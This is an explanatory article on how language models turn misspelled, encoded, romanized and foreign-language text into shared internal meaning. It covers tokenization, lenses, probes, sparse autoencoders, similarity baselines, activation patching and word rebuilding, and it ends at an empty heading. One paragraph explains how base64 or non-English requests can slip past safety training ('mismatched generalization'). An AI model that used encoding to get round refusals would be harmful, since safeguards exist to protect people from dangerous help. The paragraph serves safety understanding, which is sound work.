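# How language models turn misspelled, encoded and foreign-language text into shared meaning, layer by layer

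## Hidden states, tokens and the question of where meaning emerges

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text. People write to these models in many languages, in borrowed scripts, with typing errors and sometimes in encoded form, and the models can handle much of it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how the models do this and at what point in the network two differently written versions of a sentence begin to look alike.

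| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | How are you? |
| Misspelled | Hwo are yuo? |
| Leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of similar-looking letters) | H0w 4r3 y0u? |
| Base64 (a standard code that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols) | SG93IGFyZSB5b3U/ |
| Romanized Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters) | aap kaise hain |
| French | Comment allez-vous ? |

A capable model will often take all six as the same greeting. A program that only compared characters would find little in common between them, because the French and Hindi lines share no words with the English one and the base64 line doesn't even have spaces. Sharing an alphabet helps less than one might expect. The Hindi example comes from *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of Indian languages written in Latin letters, which stresses that the vocabulary and grammar of such sentences remain entirely those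 of the native language. A text's surface form is its exact characters, script and language. Its canonical form is the correctly spelled, normally processed version that researchers compare with an altered one.

Models handle many languages well, but their performance varies with language and script. On Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 99.6% of its English score in French, 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, according to Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page. The page also advises users to submit text in its native script rather than in transliteration. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models sort real health messages from Indian and Nepali users by urgency. Among the strongest models they tested, a combined accuracy measure (weighted F1) averaged 1 to 8 points lower for romanized messages than for native-script ones.

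### Tokens

Most language models receive text as tokens rather than as raw letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. As *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes, the tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary in which every entry has a number, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, the token's embedding, in a table. One vocabulary may hold "dogs" as a single entry, while another holds "dog" and "s" as separate entries that the model has to combine. The numbers don't record that "dog" and "dogs" share three letters.

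A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from the statistics of a sample of text. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, starts from single bytes, merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the sample into a new unit, and repeats. Frequent words end up whole and rarer ones are split into pieces, which is why this is called subword tokenization. The pieces need not mean anything. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness".

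This is why a small change in spelling or spacing can greatly change the model's input. Few misspellings are common enough to have their own vocabulary entry ("teh" may be an exception, if the tokenizer was built from unedited web text), so a typo usually breaks a familiar word into fragments. Altıntaş and colleagues show that after one spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the Llama-3.2 tokenizer returns "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", none of which is a word in the original phrase. Romanization can also break words into more tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a tokenizer designed for Indian languages uses 1.65 tokens per Hindi word in native script and 2.73 for the same text in Latin letters. For Tamil, the figures are 2.31 and 5.96.

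A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the tokens by keeping every letter in place and changing only how the text was split. A model might receive a space, "c" and "at", for example, where it would normally receive " cat" as one token. None of the three models tested had trained on text split this way. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was its own token. The weakest model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, kept 73.1% and 62.0% respectively. The usual token sequence therefore helps a model but isn't essential.

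Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters, identical except for the tokenizer, and asked them easy questions, such as the capital of France, in altered forms that native speakers had devised. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages. With styled Unicode characters, which human readers barely notice, they lost 53%. These models are small, but a version with 7 billion parameters lost nearly as much overall as the 1-billion version with the same tokenizer (22% against 26%), and the much larger industry models in the comparison were only modestly more robust.

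### Layers and the residual stream

Once the tokens have become vectors, the network passes them through a series of processing steps called layers. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer design. Llama-2-7B, a much-studied model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each vector consists of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt produces ten vectors after every layer, or 320 in all, besides the ten embeddings it began with. Each of these 320 vectors is a hidden state, which is the state of one token position after one layer.

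A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, in this form:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP components. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that any hidden state equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all attention and MLP components up to that layer. This running sum is the residual stream. The embedding of the input token, with its particular script and spelling, remains a term in the sum at every layer. The six greetings start from different embeddings, so their hidden states can converge only if later additions cancel or outweigh the differences.

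Attention moves information between positions. For each token, an attention component compares that token's vector with those at the same and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's residual stream. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Attention brings information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and the MLP there combines the parts into a stronger signal for the bridge itself.

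In the models covered here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "appiness" is the only one of the three fragments whose state can draw on all of them. Researchers studying a whole word therefore usually examine the state at its last token, and those studying the meaning of a whole prompt often examine the state at the prompt's last token.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model emits a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

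### Readable, similar, used

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in both plain and misspelled English. Saying that the two versions "mean the same thing inside the model" can refer to at least three claims, each needing different evidence.

One claim is that the meaning is readable, which means that an outside method can recover what the text is about from the hidden state for the misspelled version. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the property of interest, such as word frequency.

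Resemblance is a stronger claim than readability. It means that the hidden state for the altered text is close to the state for the canonical text, usually measured by the angle between the two vectors (cosine similarity). A model could encode the topic of a French sentence along one set of directions and the topic of its English translation along another. Two separate probes could then read the topic accurately even though the states had little in common. *TokDrift* (2025) tested resemblance in computer code. It applied rewrite rules that changed how code splits into tokens, then compared the hidden states of Qwen-32B before and after the rewrite, at the last token of each changed stretch. Similarity was high in the middle layers and fell again at the final one. A high similarity score means little without knowing how high unrelated sentences score.

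The remaining claim is that the model uses the resemblance between states to produce its answer. Two states might be close while the parts of the network that determine the answer depend on the small difference between them, or on another position altogether. To test the claim, researchers copy a state, or one component of it, from one run into another and see whether the output changes accordingly. If removing information has no effect, that does not prove the model did not use it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the same information may travel by a second route.

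A case from Khullar and colleagues suggests that a system can register what a text says and still fail to act on it. GPT-4o received a romanized Hindi message asking what one should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy. It chose the label "insufficient information", but its written justification described the message as apparently a general inquiry, which fits the label "non-emergency". A similar question in Marathi, written in native script, got the right label. The model wrote the justification after choosing the label, so the justification is weak evidence about the hidden states behind the choice.

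### Reading a token and predicting the next one

A second distinction is between representing the current token and predicting the next one. The hidden state at position *i* begins as the embedding of token *i*, but training rewards the network for turning it into a prediction of token *i* + 1. This change has to happen somewhere between the first and last layers.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, tracked this change in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix early to show which tokens score highest at a middle layer. One example passage, on the Fourier transform, contains the words "musical chord into the intensities". At the position of "chord", the lens returns "chord" up to layer 9 and "into", the following word, from layer 18. At the position of "musical", it still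 returns "musical" at layer 20. Averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the change came at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern at different depths.

In the middle layers, the lens often returned nothing sensible. At some positions the top-ranked tokens were programming terms such as "BoxDecoration". These layers may still hold the information, but in a form that the output matrix does not fit. *InTraVisTo* (2025) notes that in models with separate input and output matrices, early layers are easier to interpret with the input embeddings and late layers with the output embeddings.

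Studies that sound alike may therefore address different questions. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know which word a state currently represents, so they compared states at the end of a split word with the input embeddings. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the unembedding matrix to the state at the last token of a prompt. One prompt lists French words with their Chinese translations and ends with the opening quotation mark before the Chinese for "fleur". When applying the matrix at that quotation mark gives the English word "flower", the result concerns the word the model is about to write. It cannot show how the model processed "fleur" a few tokens earlier.

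The drop in similarity that *TokDrift* recorded at the final layer needs the same careful interpretation. The state at that layer serves mainly to predict the next token, so two versions of a text may diverge there without losing the meaning they shared in earlier layers. Some researchers avoid relying on a single position. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists averaging over all tokens of a response as a common alternative to using the last token. Averaging reduces the influence of any one position, but it mixes states that represent the input with states that predict the next token.

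This matters for safety because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training may cover fewer kinds of text than the models can understand. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, uses the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where safety training fails to extend to a domain in which the model already has the relevant abilities. A model that learned base64 from the web, but learned to refuse mainly from plainly worded requests, might comply with an encoded request that it would decline in ordinary English. Testing has a similar bias. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) observes that public tests of dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities are concentrated in English, and that a model's safety in English may not carry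 over to other languages. The harmful meaning could be readable in the hidden states at the request's tokens, yet have too little effect on the state from which the model begins its reply to produce a refusal.

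## Tools for reading and testing a hidden state

Researchers have to work directly with vectors of several thousand numbers to find out whether a hidden state contains a meaning and whether that meaning affects the reply. Most of their tools only read these vectors, but with activation patching, researchers change them and record what happens to the output.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
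|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One hidden state | A probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| Tuned lens | One hidden state, passed through a correction trained for its layer | The same, but closer to the model's final prediction |
| Patchscopes | One hidden state and a new prompt | Text that the model writes about the state |
| Linear probe | One hidden state | A label such as "French" or "harmful" |
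| Sparse autoencoder | One hidden state | A short list of active features, with strengths |
| Cosine similarity | Two hidden states | A number from −1 to 1 |
| Activation patching | A hidden state from one run, copied into another run | The second run's output, changed or unchanged |

### The logit lens

The logit lens is possible because hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the unembedding matrix also fits the earlier ones. A blogger known as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and described the results in the post *interpreting GPT*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula:

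logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each row of W_U is the vector for one token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the state, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

A toy model with three tokens and two coordinates shows how to interpret the output. The first coordinate stands for meaning and the second for language. The token vectors are flower (1, 1), 花 (1, −1), which is Chinese for "flower", and stone (−1, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, two states give these results:

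| State | Scores for flower, 花, stone | Probabilities for flower, 花, stone |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 | 73%, 27%, 0.2% |
| (3, −2) | 1, 5, −5 | 2%, 98%, almost 0% |

In the upper row, the English word scores clearly higher, although the state contains six times as much of the meaning "flower" as of the language "English". If the language coordinate were exactly 0, the two words would tie. "Flower" can therefore rank first at a middle layer when the state mostly represents meaning and leans only slightly towards English. That ranking doesn't establish that the model has chosen an English word and will translate it later.

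The method would fail if a network rotated its vectors at every layer. No information would be lost, but the output matrix would work only on the final layer's vectors. The 2020 post gives two possible reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next, and a training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. The lens in effect sets the additions of all remaining layers to zero.

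*PatchLens* (2026) points out that a later layer may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In an example from the post, a text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it up to "say". GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma", but the lens at that position shows the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept a record of "plasma" somewhere to copy it.

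The lens also misses any part of a state that is at right angles to the token vectors, as Wendler and colleagues stress. Suppose the toy states have a third coordinate that is 1 when the prompt calls for an answer in Chinese, and that this coordinate is 0 in every token vector. The lens then gives identical probabilities for the states (3, 0.5, 0) and (3, 0.5, 1), but later layers could still use the third coordinate to change the answer from "flower" to 花.

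The raw lens is least reliable in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the patterns of variation among hidden states in Pythia 12B differ more the further apart the layers are. The output matrix fits only the final layer's pattern. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some vocabulary entries whatever the text was. The researchers measured this bias with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and got 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

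*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the raw lens in early layers. Most of the lens's top tokens there fell outside the thousand most frequent ones, probably because tens of thousands of tokens are outside that thousand and a nearly random readout will usually land on one of them. The lack of a recognisable word in early layers is therefore poor evidence that the meaning is absent.

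The readouts described so far concern the next token. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to identify the current word instead, so they replaced W_U with the input embedding matrix. For example, after splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", they checked whether the state at "ts" was closest to the embedding of "cats". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so there is no choice to make in that model. With either matrix, the method can identify only words that have their own vocabulary entry. A word like "unhappiness", which enters as three tokens, has no single vector to match.

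### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for the drift between layers. For each layer they train a matrix A and a vector b, and pass the state through them before applying the ordinary lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts only A and b, which start out changing nothing, to bring the lens's output as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final prediction. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), decoding accuracy in the middle layers was about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear one. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether their lens depended on the same information as the model. They removed the directions in the hidden states that most influenced the lens, and found that these also tended to have an unusually large effect on the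 model's output.

The training target can hide a pivot language, meaning a language whose words appear in middle layers although neither the input nor the output uses it. Suppose the toy model's middle-layer state is (3, 0.5, 1), where the last coordinate records that the answer should be Chinese. The raw lens gives "flower" 73%. The final state is (3, −2, 1), which gives 花 98%. A correction trained on many prompts could learn to subtract 2.5 times the third coordinate from the second, because doing so predicts the final output well. It would turn the middle state into (3, −2, 1) and report 花 at 98%, hiding the original middle state's slight lean towards English.

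Wendler and colleagues chose the raw lens for this reason, arguing that the tuned lens would "optimize away" the signal they wanted to measure. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, 2026) later applied both lenses to the same states and found that the tuned lens did shift probability towards the language of the task. The tuned lens is more reliable for measuring how early the final answer becomes predictable, while the raw lens is more likely to show an intermediate word that the answer will not contain.

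*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the tuned lens has a similar weakness with multi-step reasoning. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, it tends to skip to the final answer. A newer method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, is meant to avoid this. It replaces the trained correction with a matrix J that estimates how a small change in a state would change the final state. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged. Results so far are mixed. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though both models are small by current standards.

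### Patchscopes

The lenses return single tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a model generate a description of a hidden state instead. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the state at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's state at a chosen layer with the saved one, and lets the model continue from there.

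The second prompt determines the output. Kaplan and colleagues used "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved state in place of X. If the model writes out "unhappiness" in full, the state at the word's final fragment contained enough information to identify the whole word. Neither version of the logit lens could have shown this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a different prompt to follow the name "Alexander the Great" through the layers. As they moved up the layers, the states at the name's last token produced descriptions first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. They also used a prompt of repeated words to try to recover a model's next-token prediction from its middle layers. From layer 10 upwards, this worked better than either lens in all four models they tested.

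A weakness of Patchscopes is that the layers after the insertion point can add knowledge that the saved state lacked. Suppose a saved state for "France" goes into the prompt "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris". The state may have contained the capital, or it may have contained only the country and the later layers supplied the capital. The second run has no access to the source prompt, so that prompt can affect the answer only through the saved state. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the state may hold the information in a form that the layers at the insertion point don't handle well.

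Researchers have since trained models specifically for this job. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one language model that turns a hidden state into a written description and another that turns the description back into a hidden state. The difference between the original state and the reconstructed one gives a measure of what the description left out.

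### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Sometimes the question is narrower, such as whether a text is in Hindi or whether a request is harmful. A linear probe answers it with a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit w and b to states with known labels and then test the probe on new ones. In the toy model, w = (0, 1) separates states that lean toward English from those that lean toward Chinese, and w = (1, 0) separates flowers from stones.

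A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the fitting procedure in the formula chooses w to match the labels, without using the weights with which later layers read the state. If every later layer of the toy model ignored the language coordinate, a language probe would still score 100%. A probe may also learn the task itself from the labels. The tuned lens trains only on the model's own predictions, which Belrose and colleagues count as an advantage.

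Probes can detect very faint traces of information. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) removed the main directions of the hidden states, which accounted for 98% of the variation, and trained a language probe on the remainder. In the layers where languages appeared most mixed, the probe still identified the language 96 to 99% of the time. Control tests help narrow down what a probe has detected. Kaplan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled fragments, then ran it again on the second-to-last fragment of each word. The classifier did much worse there, so common combinations of fragments could not explain its success at the end of the word.

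A probe needs a label chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, because it learns a large dictionary of directions from the hidden states themselves and rebuilds each state from a few of them. In the notation of Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, a state h becomes

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + b_dec

The first line computes how active each feature is, using a function σ that sets most activities to zero. The second line multiplies each active feature's direction d_f by its activity a_f and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. For Gemma-3-4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, Qian and Scherrer used a dictionary of about 262,000 features, of which roughly 100 to 150 were active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature might be active on Swedish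 text and another on text about flowers.

Any analysis based on features leaves out the difference between h and ĥ. Qian and Scherrer measured the quality of the approximation as 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖. It was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, but 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and only 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. Failing to find a feature for a language in the Llama model is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

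### Cosine similarity and its baseline

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two states are, is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The toy states (3, 0.5) and (3, −2) have a cosine of 0.73. They share a meaning but favour different words, and the cosine alone doesn't show which part matched.

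In real models the raw cosine is misleading, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, a property called anisotropy. In the toy model, the states for a flower, (3, 0.5), and a stone, (−3, 0.5), have a cosine of −0.95. If every state gets an extra coordinate of 20, which carries no information about the text, that cosine rises to 0.96. The cosine between the English-leaning and Chinese-leaning flowers rises from 0.73 to 0.99, so the unrelated pair now looks almost as similar as the translation pair.

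*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity of any two tokens. Holmström and colleagues compared random pairs of hidden states in 21 models, using the layers where languages mixed most, and found average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives a hypothetical example of why this matters: if two words have a similarity of 0.95 but randomly chosen words average 0.99, the pair is less alike than chance, even though 0.95 sounds high.

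A cosine therefore needs a baseline from unrelated texts. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared questions that mix two languages with versions in one language, and adjusted each similarity s by the average similarity μ of unrelated questions at the same layer:

adjusted similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

The adjusted score is 0 when two states are no more alike than those of unrelated texts, and 1 when they point in the same direction. With a baseline of 0.96, the two flowers in the toy example score about 0.8. When the baseline μ is close to 1, the adjustment can make small fluctuations look like large effects. With a baseline of 0.99, for example, a raw difference of 0.005 becomes 0.5. Partly for this reason, Park and colleagues plotted unadjusted scores when they followed individual layers.

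The baseline also has to match the comparison. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) averages over 1,000 random pairs of single tokens per layer, but Park and colleagues average the states of all tokens in each question before comparing questions. Averaging removes much of what distinguishes individual tokens, so a single-token baseline would be too low for whole questions. It would also be too low if every prompt ended in the same words and the researcher compared only the last token. Other measures include retrieval, which checks whether a sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation, and CKA, which compares the pattern of distances among many sentences at once.

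### Activation patching

High similarity between hidden states doesn't show whether the model uses what they share. Activation patching tests this by copying a hidden state (the donor) from one run into the same layer of another. Suppose the toy model is about to write 花, and a researcher replaces its middle state (3, 0.5) with the stone state (−3, 0.5). If the model writes the Chinese for "stone", the meaning coordinate at that position affects the answer. If it still writes 花, the answer must depend on something else.

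A changed output shows that the donor carried something that matters, but not what it was. A state taken from a successful English translation carries the meaning of a particular sentence, and it may also carry a general signal to write English. Qian and Scherrer separated the two with control donors. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one. They then repeated the test with three substitutes:

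- the state from a good run on a different sentence
- the average state over all the good runs
- the difference between the average good state and the average bad state, which they added to the existing state instead of replacing it

A direction that researchers add in this way is called a steering vector.

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the researchers copied hidden states from runs that translated into English into runs that translated into other languages. They scored the output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Copying the state from a run on the same sentence raised the score above that of the unaltered run by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. As a control, they copied the state from a run on an unrelated sentence, which produced almost the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points.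 The state copied at layer 16 therefore supplied the instruction to write English rather than the sentence's meaning.

Meaning appeared one layer later. On four-option reading questions, accuracy with the matching donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With a donor from a different question, accuracy levelled off at 0.26, about chance.

Patching can also test the features a sparse autoencoder finds. When the donor run was translating into English, copying its whole state made 76 to 97% of outputs English. When Qian and Scherrer instead removed features tied to the original language and added features tied to English, only 0 to 5% of outputs were English. For closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, fifty features accounted for over 90% of the direction separating the two languages at layers 24 and 25, but changing such features didn't switch the output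 from one to the other. Copying the entire state rarely did either, which suggests that the language difference had almost no effect on the output from that position, even though it was easy to read there.

Despite that failure, the model may still use the distinction elsewhere, because each test changed only one vector, at one token position and one layer. If the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish depends on other positions, or on several layers at once, replacing a single state would leave most of the signal in place. A successful patch shows that the information is available at that state, but the computation that produced it may have taken place earlier or at another token.

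## How word fragments are rebuilt into words

When a tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the model has to work out the word from its pieces, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2022 study in which Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", although the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". The model also needs detokenization to read misspelled text, because a typo usually breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. The model must combine these fragments before any hidden state can resemble the one for the intact word.

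### Early evidence from Llama-2-7B

Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split each at random into two to five tokens. At every layer of Llama-2-7B, they compared the hidden state at the last token with the model's input embeddings, and counted a success if the nearest embedding was that of the intact word. The success rate began to rise after layer 4, peaked at over 80% near layer 15 and then fell, probably because later states are used to predict the next token.

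They repeated the test with typos made by swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one. "Develpoment", for example, reaches the model as the tokens "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". At the best layers, about 40% of the misspelled words matched the embedding of the correct spelling, and 66% did so in at least one layer. The rate was lower than for artificially split words, which is unsurprising because a typo changes the letters as well as the tokens.

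For words that always take several tokens, the researchers used Patchscopes to have the model repeat the word from the state at its last token alone. The model succeeded for 64% of words with states from layers 5 to 7, but no layer's state worked for 22.6%. Some of those failures may come from the method, and others may occur because the model has barely learned the word. The researchers' classifier for telling real words from shuffled fragments reached 89% accuracy, and the real words it misclassified were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

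Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention first gathers information from the earlier fragments and that the MLPs then supply the whole word. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the last fragment of a two-token word attended to the first fragment more strongly than ordinary whole words attended to the word before them, but from layer 3 to layer 17 it attended less strongly. The whole word also appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. When the researchers deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, about 5% of the total, recovery of words such as "eat" + "ing" fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs made almost no difference.

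The deletions also made the model's answers less accurate. When a country's name was split into two pieces, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time. Random deletions reduced this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%.

Kamoda and colleagues found signs of the attention step in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. The first attention layer attends more to nearby positions regardless of the tokens, and some of its attention heads (the layer's parallel units) also score particular pairs of fragments highly. In one head, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" is "Liber", and for "iens" it is " sap", as in "sapiens".

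Once a model has formed a word from its fragments, the fragments become harder to identify from its hidden states. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. At the last token of multi-token words, and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. The researchers call this token erasure and think it happens because the model overwrites the fragments as it forms the larger unit.

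"Erasure" may be too strong a word. The drop shows that the information is no longer in the directions these probes use, but it may remain elsewhere in the state, and researchers have since recovered exact inputs from hidden states. Erasure is also a poor way to detect individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units that Llama-2-7B treats as wholes, the list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

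### Attention and MLP in layer 1

The early studies did not establish which component of which layer combines the fragments. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to answer this for English words in Llama-2-7B. Their 8,933 test words were ones the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so each split version could be compared with an intact one. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the state at the split word's last fragment and the state at the intact word's single token.

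Splits of the same word can differ greatly in canonicity. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts nearly the same next tokens as after the intact word "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split is less canonical even though it separates a real verb from its ending. In four of the six words for which Busigin and Pinter print a good and a bad split, the bad one ends in a single letter, as in "show" + "n" and "media" + "n".

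Raw cosine similarities can be misleading, so the researchers checked canonicity against the model's predictions. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, 78% led to the same top next-token prediction as the intact word, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words with one fragment in common. Each pair contained a successful split and a failed one:

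| Shared fragment | Successful split | Failed split | Where the two runs differ at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | Only in the earlier fragment, which attention must bring in |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | Only in the last fragment, where the word forms |

They then copied one component's output, at the last fragment, from the successful run into the failed one. If the copied output carries what matters, the run that received "err" + "or" should end up with a state like that of "poor". They scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed. For pairs with the same last fragment, copying the attention output of layer 1 gave:

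gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed) = (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) ≈ 53%

The three values are average similarities to the successful word's intact form. No other single component had as large an effect. Copying the same output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Between separate words, in phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the patch closed only 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

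For pairs with the same first fragment, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, because attention had carried nearly identical information in both runs. Copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. This figure and the earlier one for attention come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added. Taken together, they show that attention brings in information about the earlier fragment and that the MLP combines it with the fragment already there. The share of runs whose top prediction matched that of the successful word also rose, from 3.5% to 27.6% with the attention patch and from 1.9% to 26.8% with the MLP patch.

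Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the embedding of the whole word, so attention doesn't produce a complete representation of the word.

It is less clear whether the MLP then looks the word up or computes it. Kaplan and colleagues describe an inner lexicon from which the MLPs retrieve words. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval of separate entries, because canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scaled the layer-1 MLP output from zero to its normal strength. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because adding half of a retrieved vector would also move the state part of the way.

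Words split into more fragments take more layers to rebuild. When the researchers copied the whole state at the last fragment, this first closed 80% of the gap at layer 2 for words of two fragments and at layer 6 for words of six. In longer words, the middle fragments pass information along. Replacing the states at all the middle positions of a five-fragment word with those from a failed run lowered canonicity by up to 21%, even though the tokens at those positions were the same in both runs.

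The layer 2 result can be reconciled with the peak near layer 15 that Kaplan and colleagues found in the same model, because the two studies measured different things. A successful patch at layer 2 means that the state already contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word. Kaplan and colleagues required the state itself to be more similar to the word's input embedding than to any other, which can happen much later.

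### Twelve models and positional encoding

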